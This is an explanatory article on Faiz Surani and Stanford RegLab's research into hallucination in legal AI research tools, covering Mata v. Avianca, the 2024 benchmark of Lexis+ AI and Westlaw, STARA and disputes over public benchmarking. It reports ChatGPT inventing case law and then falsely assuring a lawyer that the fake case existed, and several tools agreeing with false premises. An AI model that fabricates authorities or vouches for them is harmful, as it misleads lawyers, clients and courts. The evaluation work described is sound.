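# Faiz Surani on the limits of retrieval and the need for transparency in legal AI

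## Legal AI and the promise of retrieval, 2023 to early 2024

Faiz Surani is a research fellow at Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab). According to Stanford Law School's page *Faiz Surani*, the lab works with federal, state and local agencies on AI and data, and its projects have prompted an overhaul of tax auditing and mapped racial covenants across millions of records. Surani's main contribution to the debate over legal AI is *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the first preregistered test of commercial AI tools for legal research. The team put its questions and methods on public record before running the test. Surani and Varun Magesh contributed equally, and Surani's name comes first on the preregistration, but the conclusions are those of all six authors.

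In 2023, the companies that sell legal research to American lawyers began adding AI systems that write answers to legal questions. They told customers that a technique called retrieval-augmented generation kept these systems from making up answers, and the test was a response to that claim. Two of the companies, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (the owner of Westlaw), have long held a near duopoly in the market, so the claim reached almost the whole profession. Magesh and colleagues note that by January 2024, at least 41 of the 100 largest US law firms were using some form of AI.

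### What a legal answer has to get right

American judges follow precedent, which is what earlier courts decided in similar cases. Only a decision's holding, the legal rule on which the outcome rests, counts as precedent. A judicial opinion also includes the facts, each side's arguments and remarks made in passing, and a lawyer who cites one of those passages as the court's ruling has misread the case.

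A holding also binds courts only within a certain territory. The federal system has 94 district courts, where trials take place, 13 courts of appeals above them and the Supreme Court at the top, and each state runs its own courts. A court's jurisdiction is the area and the kind of dispute it has authority over. A ruling by one federal court of appeals does not bind the courts under another, and two courts of appeals can disagree for years, so the right answer to a legal question may depend on where the client is.

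A holding can also stop being law when a later decision overrules it. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court tested abortion restrictions by asking whether they placed an "undue burden" on the woman. The Court overruled *Casey*, including that test, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), but the text of *Casey* remains unchanged in every legal database. A citation can therefore refer to a real case and still be wrong, because the case comes from the wrong court, is no longer good law, or never held what the lawyer says it held.

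### How a language model produces false law

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues describe it in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) as a function from text to text. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Training adjusts those probabilities to fit the training text.

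The model does not look anything up during this procedure. The training text repeats the correct details of a famous case so often that the most likely continuation is usually true. It may contain almost nothing about an obscure case, but a judge's name, a volume number and a year are still likely continuations because legal citations take that form. The model can reproduce the form of legal writing fluently because its training text contains so much of it, and it is just as fluent when the content is wrong. Dahl and colleagues ran most of their experiments at a "temperature" of zero, a setting at which the model always takes its most likely answer, and false answers were still common, so randomness is not the main cause.

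The best-known example reached a federal court in New York in March 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because it was filed too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. His firm had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a "super search engine". He asked it to argue the point, then to supply supporting cases, then to show him more. Judge Castel wrote in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) that "the chatbot complied by making them up."

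One of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, came with a docket number, a page in the official reports and a panel of three real judges, one of whom sits on a different court. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz could not find the full opinion when he looked for it, but he did not tell the court. When he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. In June 2023 Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, the colleague who had signed the filing and their firm. He stressed that the record would have looked quite different if they had owned up early.

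Some of the citations inside the fake *Varghese* opinion were real, a less famous detail of the order that matters more for what came later. *In re Rimstat*, for instance, exists, and the name and page number were right, but it concerns penalties for lawyers' misconduct and does not discuss the bankruptcy rule at issue. Someone had to read the case to catch the error, because checking only that it existed would not have revealed it.

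### How often the chatbots of 2023 were wrong

*Mata* was a single case, so Dahl and colleagues set out to measure how often such errors occur. (Surani is thanked in the paper but is not an author; Magesh, Matthew Dahl, Mirac Suzgun and Daniel Ho, RegLab's director, worked on both studies.) The researchers drew 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts and asked fourteen kinds of question about them, making more than 800,000 queries to four models: OpenAI's ChatGPT 4 and ChatGPT 3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The easiest questions concerned facts from a case's caption, such as which court decided it. Harder ones asked for a quotation, the year the case was overruled, or its central holding.

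For nine of the fourteen kinds of question, the team had the answers in separate data sets, and the hallucination rate was the share of replies that failed to match them. Refusals did not count as hallucinations. The other five kinds had no answer key, so the team asked each question twice at a higher temperature and used GPT-4 to look for contradictions between the two replies, reasoning that contradictory answers cannot both be true. This method gives only a minimum hallucination rate, because a model can make the same mistake twice.

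On the questions with known answers, hallucination rates ran from 58% for ChatGPT 4 to 88% for Llama 2. Magesh and colleagues give the study's range as 58% to 82%, and *Hallucinating Law* (2024), the researchers' own summary for Stanford HAI, gives 69% to 88%, based on an early version of the study that did not include ChatGPT 4. When asked whether one decision agreed with another, the models did about as well as random guessing. They did best at confirming that a case existed, but partly because they tended to say yes about any case, which is roughly what happened to Schwartz. They also tended to accept false premises. If a user asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, a model might supply reasons, although she had joined the majority.

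These numbers describe 2023 models answering without retrieval, so they don't show the error rate of systems on sale today. The study's forecast has held up better. Dahl and colleagues expected that models connected to legal databases would soon "solve or at least mask" errors on questions that a database can answer. Surani and his co-authors went on to test whether retrieval had solved the problem or masked it.

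### Retrieval as the remedy

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) first fetches documents relevant to a query, then has a language model write its answer from them. Retrieval works much like a search engine. It may match keywords, or it may convert the query and the documents into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are closer together for texts with similar meanings, and pick the documents closest to the query. For generation, the software places the retrieved text in the prompt with the user's question, and the model writes a reply.

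Magesh and colleagues illustrate the difference by asking what year the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*. Without documents, a model has to produce the year from what it learned in training. That will probably work for *Brown*, the 1954 school segregation case, but for a case that hardly anyone has written about, it can produce a realistic year that is wrong. With RAG, the system looks up the case name in a legal database and gives the model the record that contains the date, so the model only has to repeat it. Magesh and colleagues compare answering without documents to a closed-book exam and answering with them to an open-book exam.

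Retrieval was a serious idea, and the legal publishers had better material to retrieve from than anyone. Both LexisNexis and Westlaw employ lawyers to summarise and classify decisions, and both run a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a case and flags when it is no longer good law (Shepard's at LexisNexis, KeyCite at Westlaw). ChatGPT in early 2023 had nothing of the kind. But the *Brown* example is about as easy as legal research gets. Unlike most questions that lawyers pay to have answered, it has one right answer, which is in a single record and needs no interpretation.

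### What the vendors promised

Casetext, a legal technology company, was first to market, launching CoCounsel, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, in March 2023. LawNext (2023), a legal technology news site, reported that users who wanted open-ended chat had to switch off a "Safety Mode", as a reminder that those results were less trustworthy. Casetext offered much stronger assurances for the product's set tasks, writing that year that CoCounsel "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'", because it answered from reliable sources or not at all. In a companion post, *AI and machine learning experts, experienced attorneys*, the company said its engineers had instructed the system to base answers on passages in its databases, "leaving no opportunity for CoCounsel to hallucinate." The same post described a process for flagging potential inaccuracies before users saw them, which would be largely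 unnecessary if CoCounsel never made up facts.

LexisNexis followed with the general release of Lexis+ AI in the United States on October 25, 2023 (LexisNexis, 2023). The headline of its press release advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", but the body made the weaker claim that the product "minimizes the risk of invented content, or hallucinations". In a 2024 post, Serena Wellen, a vice president of product management at the company, claimed "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" but also wrote that "our promise is not perfection". The two statements are compatible only because the first is limited to "linked" citations, which lead to documents that exist in the LexisNexis collection. Wellen told users to check any citation that came without a link.

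Thomson Reuters bought Casetext for $650 million in 2023. In November of that year, it added AI-Assisted Research to Westlaw Precision, its main research platform (LawNext, 2023). In Thomson Reuters' *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*, which the RegLab paper dates to December 2023, the product director Erik Lindberg defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false" and said, "We avoid that by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". He also advised customers to check the sources and treat the answer as a starting point.

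Critics have most often quoted a remark by Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, who said in a February 2024 LawNext podcast that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero." LawNext later printed the surrounding passage. Dahn had been describing how GPT-4 or ChatGPT alone, when his team gave them legal research questions, would make up cases, statutes, citations and even the elements of a legal claim. He concluded that when the model was given the right material, it seldom invented case names and statutes. He was talking about invented authorities in Westlaw's own research tool, so his claim was narrower and more believable than "nearly zero" suggests on its own. The company's own write-up of the conversation, in Legal Current, also quotes him as saying that the tool "should not be used as a replacement for thorough research".

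The companies defined "hallucination" differently. In that interview, Dahn used it to mean a case or statute that does not exist. Lindberg's definition covered any plausible falsehood, whether or not it involved a real case, and LexisNexis's guarantee applied to the links in its answers. Magesh and colleagues point out that under the LexisNexis usage, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would qualify as hallucination-free. Their own definition also covers false statements of law and real sources that do not support the claim. Dahn later accepted part of the complaint about vocabulary. In August 2024, *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024) proposed replacing "hallucination" with "errors" or "inaccuracies", since people often define "hallucination" narrowly as fabrication, "which is just one type of error".

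A lawyer deciding whether to buy one of these products in early 2024 would have had trouble telling which sense applied, and had no published error rate to consult. Casetext reported some 4,000 hours of work on about 30,000 legal questions before launch, but did not say how many of the answers had been wrong.

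## How far retrieval reduces hallucination: the 2024 test and later evidence

In the spring of 2024, Magesh and colleagues asked three retrieval tools 202 legal questions: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters chatbot that searches only the practice guides its in-house lawyers write. For comparison, they asked the same questions of GPT-4, which had no documents to consult. They had registered the questions on March 22, so they could not pick the ones that made the tools look worst. They tested Westlaw's tool in late May, a month after the others, because Thomson Reuters had at first refused access.

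Eighty questions were general research, such as bar exam problems and requests to state a well-known rule. Seventy depended on place or date. One asked whether employers in the Sixth Circuit, which covers federal appeals from Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Another 22 had a false premise, such as a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from someone's solar panels. The last 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The team slightly reworded 15 questions after registering them, and leaving those out lowers the hallucination rates by one to four percentage points.

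### How the team graded the answers

Suppose a lawyer asks whether the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer that says yes and cites *Obergefell v. Hodges* is correct and grounded, and the team counted it as accurate. An answer that says yes but cites *Miranda v. Arizona* is misgrounded, because that 1966 case concerns police warnings, not marriage. An answer that says no is incorrect. The team counted both misgrounded and incorrect answers as hallucinations. It classed a yes with no citation as incomplete, along with refusals, because such an answer says nothing false but gives the lawyer no authority to cite.

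Graders marked an answer incorrect if it contained any false statement, even an irrelevant one. An answer that covered only part of the question still counted as correct if everything in it was true.

Three people graded the answers by hand. A fourth regraded a sample of 48, using only the written instructions, and agreed with the original grade 85.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77. That is good for legal work of this kind, though the fourth grader still disagreed with about one grade in seven.

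### What the test found

The last column of this table leaves out incomplete answers and follows from the paper's raw counts.

| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, without retrieval | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

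All three retrieval tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but none came near zero. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate only because it left most questions unanswered. When it gave a complete answer, that answer was wrong or misgrounded nearly half the time. After setting incomplete answers aside, Magesh and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-4 and either Thomson Reuters product. Only Lexis+ AI's answers were clearly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

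The comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval. The team told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it refuse less often but make more errors. The commercial tools also differ from GPT-4 in ways their makers do not disclose. A better experiment would run the same model with and without retrieved documents.

The results by question type are more informative, although the groups are small. On the 30 factual questions, which resemble the *Brown* example in that one record holds the answer, GPT-4 hallucinated 17 times. Lexis+ AI hallucinated once but gave 14 incomplete answers. On 20 questions about well-established rules, such as the four factors of fair use in copyright, GPT-4 made one error and Westlaw made nine. GPT-4 had presumably learned those rules in training, so retrieval had little to add and gave Westlaw's tool more material to misread. Westlaw's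 answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for errors.

### Why retrieval falls short in law

Magesh and colleagues had reasons to expect these results. There may be no single document that settles a legal question, and a new question may have no settled answer. A search for similar text does not show whether a decision is binding. Even with the right documents, the model has to identify the holdings and combine several sources.

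A question about a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, shows how retrieving text by similarity can go wrong. When the team asked for his notable opinions, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision from a federal court in Virginia. The search probably picked it because the plaintiff was named William Luther and the short order uses the word "judge" nine times. The answer also implied that a Judge Ellis had written the decision, but Judge Brinkema wrote it. Because the citation was real, the answer was still "hallucination-free" in LexisNexis's sense. Lexis+ AI got both of the test's questions about Wilgarten wrong, while GPT-4, which had no retrieval, got neither wrong.

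The *Casey* error is harder to catch. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI gave *Casey*'s undue burden standard as current law, although *Dobbs* had overruled *Casey*. The tool cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court has overturned and that LexisNexis's citator marked favourably. But the answer relied on the part of *Reynolds* that describes *Casey*. A lawyer who clicked the link would have needed to know about *Dobbs* to see the problem.

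Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake while citing three articles that all discuss *Casey*'s reversal, one of them with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. The search had found the right articles, but the answer still gave the old rule.

### Search errors and reading errors

Each tool lists the documents it retrieved, so the team could compare them with the answer and infer what went wrong. Many hallucinations had more than one cause. On Lexis+ AI, the most common cause was poor retrieval, which contributed to 47% of hallucinations. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, the tool retrieved a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Inapplicable authority, meaning a real source that does not govern the question, contributed to 38%.

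In Westlaw, by contrast, reasoning errors contributed to 61% of hallucinations, inapplicable authority to 23% and poor retrieval to 20%. One answer stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which no state court can do. Another stated that a court had recognised users' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited only reported what the game's owner, the defendant, had announced. Better search alone would not fix mistakes like this one, because the tool had already found the relevant passage and misread it.

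These percentages are informed guesses, since the companies do not reveal which passages reached the model. They suggest that better retrieval would help LexisNexis more than Westlaw.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a mistaken user, was an expected weakness but contributed to at most 6% of any tool's hallucinations. When the team asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process, Lexis+ AI replied that negligence is not enough and cited supporting cases. GPT-4, which had no retrieval, also hallucinated on only two of 22 false-premise questions, so retrieval may explain little of this result. The grading also helped, because "I cannot find any information" counted as a correct answer to these questions. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, a law librarian's 2026 review, ranks sycophancy among the most dangerous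 patterns and cites this test. The test's numbers give that ranking little support, though the review also draws on later studies of other tools.

Magesh and colleagues also found that several of Westlaw's answers stated a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. One answer about the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court of equity decide related legal claims, included an exception with no citation. The wording came from a 2003 Missouri appeals decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. The decision appeared only in the search results below the answer. The researchers suspect that Westlaw adds citations after writing the text and suppresses any that its citator has flagged as bad law. If so, the claim stays in the answer without the citation or its warning, and lawyers lose the easiest way to check the statements most likely to be false.

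### What the rates can and cannot show

The team chose hard questions because lawyers need research most when the law is unsettled and because the vendors had made broad claims. The 17% and 33% figures therefore do not estimate how often a lawyer would encounter a hallucination in everyday work. Estimating that would require knowing what customers ask, which only the vendors know. The test was designed to check whether retrieval had eliminated hallucination, and it showed that it had not.

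The test also used only 202 questions, so chance alone could move each rate by five to seven percentage points either way. That is too little to explain the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw, but it could explain smaller differences. The rates describe products from the spring of 2024. Lexis+ AI's answers were already changing during the test, and LexisNexis released a second generation soon afterwards.

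A tool that makes many errors can still be useful. Magesh and colleagues thought these products could offer "considerable value" as the first step of research. They did not measure what happens when a person checks and corrects the output.

### A randomised trial with law students

A trial in the autumn of 2024 came closer to measuring that. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine, researchers gave 127 law students from Michigan and Minnesota six tasks each, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with a retrieval tool called Vincent AI, and two with OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model with no legal database. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer. The researchers assigned the tools to tasks at random.

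*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports that both o1-preview and Vincent AI improved the quality of students' work. They also raised productivity on five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. o1-preview deepened the students' analysis. Students who used Vincent AI had about as many hallucinations in their work as students without AI. Work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, according to a passage from the paper that vLex, Vincent's maker, quotes in *Ready for Primetime*. The 127 students did at most 254 assignments with o1-preview, so hallucinations were uncommon even with that model.

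This does not contradict the RegLab test, because Magesh and colleagues graded the tools' answers, while Schwarcz and colleagues graded the work students submitted after a chance to correct it. The trial also included none of the products RegLab tested, and its two tools differed in more than retrieval. One of the trial's researchers argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that what matters is whether lawyers with AI outperform comparable lawyers without it. That is the right comparison for a firm deciding whether to buy a tool, but a lawyer deciding how closely to check a particular answer still needs the tool's own error rate.

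### STARA: a system designed around statutes

Surani has also tried to build a better system for researching statutes. Lawyers and officials often need every provision on a subject, but most AI research tools gather only some of the relevant documents and summarise them. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), which works through a legal code piece by piece.

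The software first splits the code into its smallest numbered units and regroups them into chunks of about 1,000 words. It then attaches the headings above each chunk, the definitions that apply to it, and the opening words of any sentence it completes, so that a reader could understand the chunk on its own. A broad keyword filter, which the user can switch off, produces a shortlist that may contain thousands of provisions. Finally, a language model checks whether each one meets the researcher's criteria.

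The attached context matters because statutes are full of fragments. One provision of the US Code contains only the words "Any efficiencies or cost savings achieved" and a short phrase about moving agencies into "the Corporation". An ordinary retrieval system fetched the neighbouring paragraphs, which did not help. STARA supplied the definition of the Corporation and the lead-in, which requires the President to send Congress a reorganisation plan.

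Surani and colleagues tested STARA by having it count federal crimes, which the Justice Department had tried and failed to do in the 1980s. STARA found 1,983 provisions, 514 more than the best earlier list. Its recall was 99.8% (the share of known provisions it found), and its precision was 98% (the share of its results that were crimes).

The team then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. With the bare text and basic instructions, recall was still 99%, but precision fell to 58% because the system had trouble telling crimes from civil penalties. Better prompts raised precision to 76%, and adding the missing beginnings and ends of sentences raised it to 96%. The full system did less well when it had to state the offence, its severity and the penalty, getting all three right only 76% of the time.

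In the best of its three runs on the same question, Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys tool found about 7% of the known crimes and cited 121 provisions of the US Code that do not exist. A commercial product backed by a legal database was still inventing law. General research agents also missed most of the crimes. Google's Deep Research found 14% and OpenAI's found 4%, though about 88% of what they returned was right.

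STARA's figures warrant some caution because its builders ran the test. They estimated precision by checking 50 results per task and measured recall against lists they knew were incomplete.

### Newer commercial tools, 2026

In March 2026, Afane, Hariri and colleagues published a larger test, *Benchmarking Legal RAG*. It ran STARA and newer survey tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. The answer key came from tables that US Department of Labor lawyers spend more than six months compiling. Surani was not an author, but the study is not an independent check because Daniel Ho worked on both it and STARA.

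STARA got 83% right, Lexis+ AI 64% and Westlaw 58%. An ordinary RAG system from earlier research had scored 66% or 70% (the paper gives both figures), so neither commercial tool beat it. Westlaw wrongly answered yes 596 times, in many cases based on laws about a related subject, while Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions it should have found. When the team asked Lexis+ AI 24 of the questions for three states at a time instead of all fifty, half of its answers changed and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

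Westlaw's interface may explain part of its poor results. It accepts only 300 characters per question, so the team had to cut background that they gave the other systems.

The answer key also had errors. Of STARA's 181 apparent false positives, 135 were real laws that the government's lawyers had missed, and counting these as correct raises its accuracy to 92%. Afane and colleagues did not make the same full correction for the commercial tools, so the 92% is not directly comparable with those tools' 58% and 64%. In a sample of 47 disputed answers, though, Westlaw was right in only 5.

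These were yes-or-no questions about statutes in a single field, so the scores cannot show whether the research assistants of 2024 have improved at the open-ended questions in the original test. But the same kind of error still occurs. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Sixth Circuit found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, by then a Westlaw product, although the authorities the brief cited were all real.

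## The dispute over access and the case for public evaluation, 2024 to 2026

In early 2024, Thomson Reuters was selling Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research to law firms but had not opened it to universities. Magesh and colleagues asked for access three times, and the company refused each time. They instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which academic Westlaw accounts included, and on May 23 published a first version of the paper comparing it with Lexis+ AI.

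Critics soon objected that the comparison was unfair. LawNext pointed out that Lexis+ AI was LexisNexis's general research tool, while Ask Practical Law AI searched only how-to guides, templates and checklists. The paper also quoted Mike Dahn's "nearly zero" remark without mentioning that it was about the Westlaw tool, which the team had not tested.

The critics' best example was a question about why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, although she did not dissent. Surani and Ho recount in *AI on Trial* (2024), their Stanford HAI post announcing the study, that one tool, Ask Practical Law AI, replied that she had dissented because of her views on international copyright. Greg Lambert, chief knowledge services officer at the law firm Jackson Walker, put the same question to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which correctly answered that she had not dissented.

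Lambert's rerun showed that the two products could behave differently. It did not affect the study's scores, because the researchers had asked about Ginsburg in a trial run, before they compiled the registered questions, and never counted the answer. But they printed it in a prominent figure and explained its status in an endnote, so readers could easily mistake it for a result.

The two sides disagree about when Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access. In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, Emily Colbert, who managed Practical Law, wrote that the company provided it in the days before publication, after the researchers offered an early look at the paper. Magesh and colleagues say access came after publication. The gap is small, since the researchers began testing the Westlaw tool on May 23 itself. Colbert did not mention the company's earlier refusals. Ho told LawNext that those refusals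 illustrated a core point of the study, that "transparency and benchmarking is sorely lacking in this space".

The revised paper came out a week after the first version. Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as either of the other two, but it also gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. The critics were right that Ask Practical Law AI was a poor stand-in, but using it had made Thomson Reuters look better on hallucination as well as worse on accuracy. The new version opened with an example in which Westlaw's tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules as stating that certain deadlines are "jurisdictional", a label that can stop a court from excusing a late filing.

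LexisNexis used the study in its marketing. In the headline of *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), dated June 1, the company said Lexis+ AI was "more than three times" as accurate as a Thomson Reuters product. That product was Ask Practical Law AI, and Lexis+ AI was only about one and a half times as accurate as the Westlaw tool, whose results had come out two days earlier.

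### The vendors' objections

Thomson Reuters maintained that Ask Practical Law AI was never meant for researching cases and statutes. Colbert wrote that her team had designed it to decline questions unrelated to its guides. That explains why it left most questions without a complete answer, but not why nearly half of its complete answers were wrong or misgrounded, since a tool that declined reliably would have declined those questions too. Magesh and colleagues note that the company advertised Practical Law as a source of "accurate answers" in all major practice areas. Adding the Westlaw tool to the study answered most of Thomson Reuters's objection.

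Jeff Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer, objected to the researchers' definition of hallucination. He told LawNext that they had taken "a wider position" than usual, although he valued their framework. According to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, he also said that the company's own data suggested "a much lower rate", but he gave no figure.

The researchers kept their definition. They argued that citing a real case that does not support the claim can be more dangerous than citing an invented one, because the error is harder to spot. Pfeifer had a point about the word, since anyone who takes the 17% as the share of answers with invented cases will be misled. But a lawyer needs to know about both kinds of error. The team published the questions, answers and grades for half of its data, so a reader who prefers a narrower definition can recount that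 half. Magesh and colleagues concede that some classifications are borderline. For example, they counted a citation to an overruled decision as misgrounded, even though it might help a lawyer begin their research.

Pfeifer's complaint about timing is still valid. The team finished its Lexis+ AI queries on April 22, and late that month LexisNexis released a second-generation system, which he said addressed many of the problems. The researchers agree that their results do not cover the newer version, and they did not rerun Lexis+ AI when they added Westlaw. But LexisNexis did not publish an error rate for the new version in its reply. The researchers also warn that a vendor can fix the errors found in a test without fixing the underlying weakness.

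He also thought the paper treated RAG systems as interchangeable. LexisNexis's system, he said, works out what the user is asking for, checks citations against Shepard's and uses data on how cases cite one another. The results support his point, since Lexis+ AI hallucinated about half as often as Westlaw's tool and mostly for different reasons. These differences limit what anyone can infer from the study about retrieval in general. They are also a good reason to test every product, because one tool's error rate doesn't reliably predict another's.

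The hardest objection to settle is about the study's choice of questions. In Thomson Reuters's published reply to the revised paper, Dahn wrote that the study included types of question the company "very rarely or never" saw. He reported about 90% accuracy in internal tests on hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer resolved their disagreements. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared that 90% with the study's 42%. This overstates the conflict, because the study also counted incomplete answers against the tool. The closer comparison is between the company's error rate of about 10% and the study's hallucination rate of 33%.

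Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *There is no free benchmark*, observe that Thomson Reuters had never before given an error rate for the tool. They think the choice of questions may explain the gap, but nobody outside the company can check because it did not publish its questions. The researchers never presented their rates as estimates of everyday use, so Dahn may be right about that. But even his figure implies that about one answer in ten contained an error.

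### Why the researchers wanted public tests

Outsiders can test most well-known AI models without asking permission. Researchers could send GPT-4 thousands of questions automatically through OpenAI's programming interface, and they had long compared general models on shared benchmarks. But LexisNexis's terms of service prohibited automated access, so Magesh and colleagues pasted each question into a chat window by hand. Legal startups such as Harvey restricted access even further. In their Stanford HAI post, Surani and Ho complained that the vendors they studied offered no systematic access, published few details about their models and reported "no evaluation results at all".

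They gave the example of Paul Weiss, a law firm with more than $2 billion in annual revenue. The firm spent nearly a year and a half testing Harvey without developing "hard metrics", because the work of checking the output made any efficiency gain difficult to measure. If a firm with those resources could not measure the tool's value, a small practice has little chance of doing so. The example supports only part of the argument, because a public benchmark could have shown how often Harvey was wrong, but not whether the firm's lawyers still saved time after checking its answers.

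Ho warned Lerner, a columnist at the LexisNexis-owned Law360, that without comparable results, the vendors with "the most grandiose marketing claims" could capture the market from more careful competitors. He wanted law firms to use their buying power to demand public benchmarks. That could work for the largest firms, but small ones have much less bargaining power.

### Vendors, academics or a public body

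Magesh and colleagues call vendor-led benchmarks a step in the right direction but "far from adequate". They cite research on facial recognition and hiring software, where vendor-run audits lacked independence and missed serious problems with accuracy and fairness. A vendor can get a flattering result without falsifying anything, by choosing tasks that suit its product, writing easy questions, or reporting an average that hides a weak area.

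Guha and colleagues give the example of Paxton AI, a legal AI startup that announced it had scored over 94% on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The task was to recognise whether one case had explicitly overruled another. It was so easy that a program that counts words and ignores their order could get nearly every answer right.

Thomson Reuters now has its own benchmark, CoCoBench. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026), the vice president for CoCounsel's reliability, describes an evaluation in which experienced attorneys reviewed the company's CoCounsel Legal product on 50 complex tasks. Alexander acknowledges that the choice of tasks determines "what 'good performance' even means", which is why the RegLab researchers do not want the seller to choose them.

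They would prefer something like the facial recognition tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. NIST has tested the technology periodically since 1994. Vendors submit their software, and the agency runs it on private data that the vendors cannot train on. The published results let buyers compare products, including how well each works for particular groups of people. Ho told Lerner that these tests had kept vendors more honest, but that a legal version would require a lot of resources.

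The comparison is weaker in one respect because the right answer to a question about eviction, unlike a match between two photographs, may depend on the county and change when a legislature passes new laws. Guha and colleagues therefore think a full test might have to cover every county every year. They also doubt that a federal agency could write good benchmarks for state law.

Thomson Reuters said in a statement to LawNext that benchmarks and definitions should be "established in partnership with those working in the industry". Dahn went further and proposed a consortium with the Stanford team, writing that he saw "a clear need for third-party evaluation". The company had a reasonable case, since academics rarely see what lawyers ask these tools and can easily write unrealistic questions. But vendors who help write the definitions can also narrow them, as LexisNexis had done with "hallucination-free".

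Lambert supported independent testing but told Lerner that the first version of the study "may have put a stain" on academic work of this kind. He suggested that law school programmes with more practical experience, such as those at Vanderbilt and Berkeley, do the testing. Four law librarians, from Harvard, Ohio State and the University of Oklahoma, proposed running their own tests with typical legal research tasks.

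Whoever runs a benchmark has to decide how much of it to publish. If the questions are public, other researchers can check them, but developers may train their models on them, deliberately or not, and a later model could then score well by reproducing memorized answers. Magesh and colleagues compromised by releasing a random half of their data set and keeping the other half for future tests. This protection is incomplete because they could test the products only by typing questions into the vendors' own systems, which gave the vendors the unreleased half too.

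### The Vals AI reports

Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, published its first comparison of legal products in February 2025. It covered four products (Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, vLex's Vincent AI, Harvey Assistant and Vecflow's Oliver) and seven tasks, including summarising documents, editing contracts and searching company filings. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reported that law firms had contributed the sample questions and documents. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025), Vals AI's software compared the responses with reference answers without revealing which tool had written them. Lawyers beat the tools at editing contracts and searching filings, while the tools did better on easy cases.

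This study was more independent than a vendor's own test, because law firms supplied the material and an outside company scored it. But the vendors still controlled what the public saw. Legaltech Hub's *Vals AI Releases Benchmarking Report Assessing Capabilities of Top Legal GenAI Platforms* explains that they could withdraw from any task or from the whole study. LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from everything except legal research, which Vals AI planned to cover in a later report.

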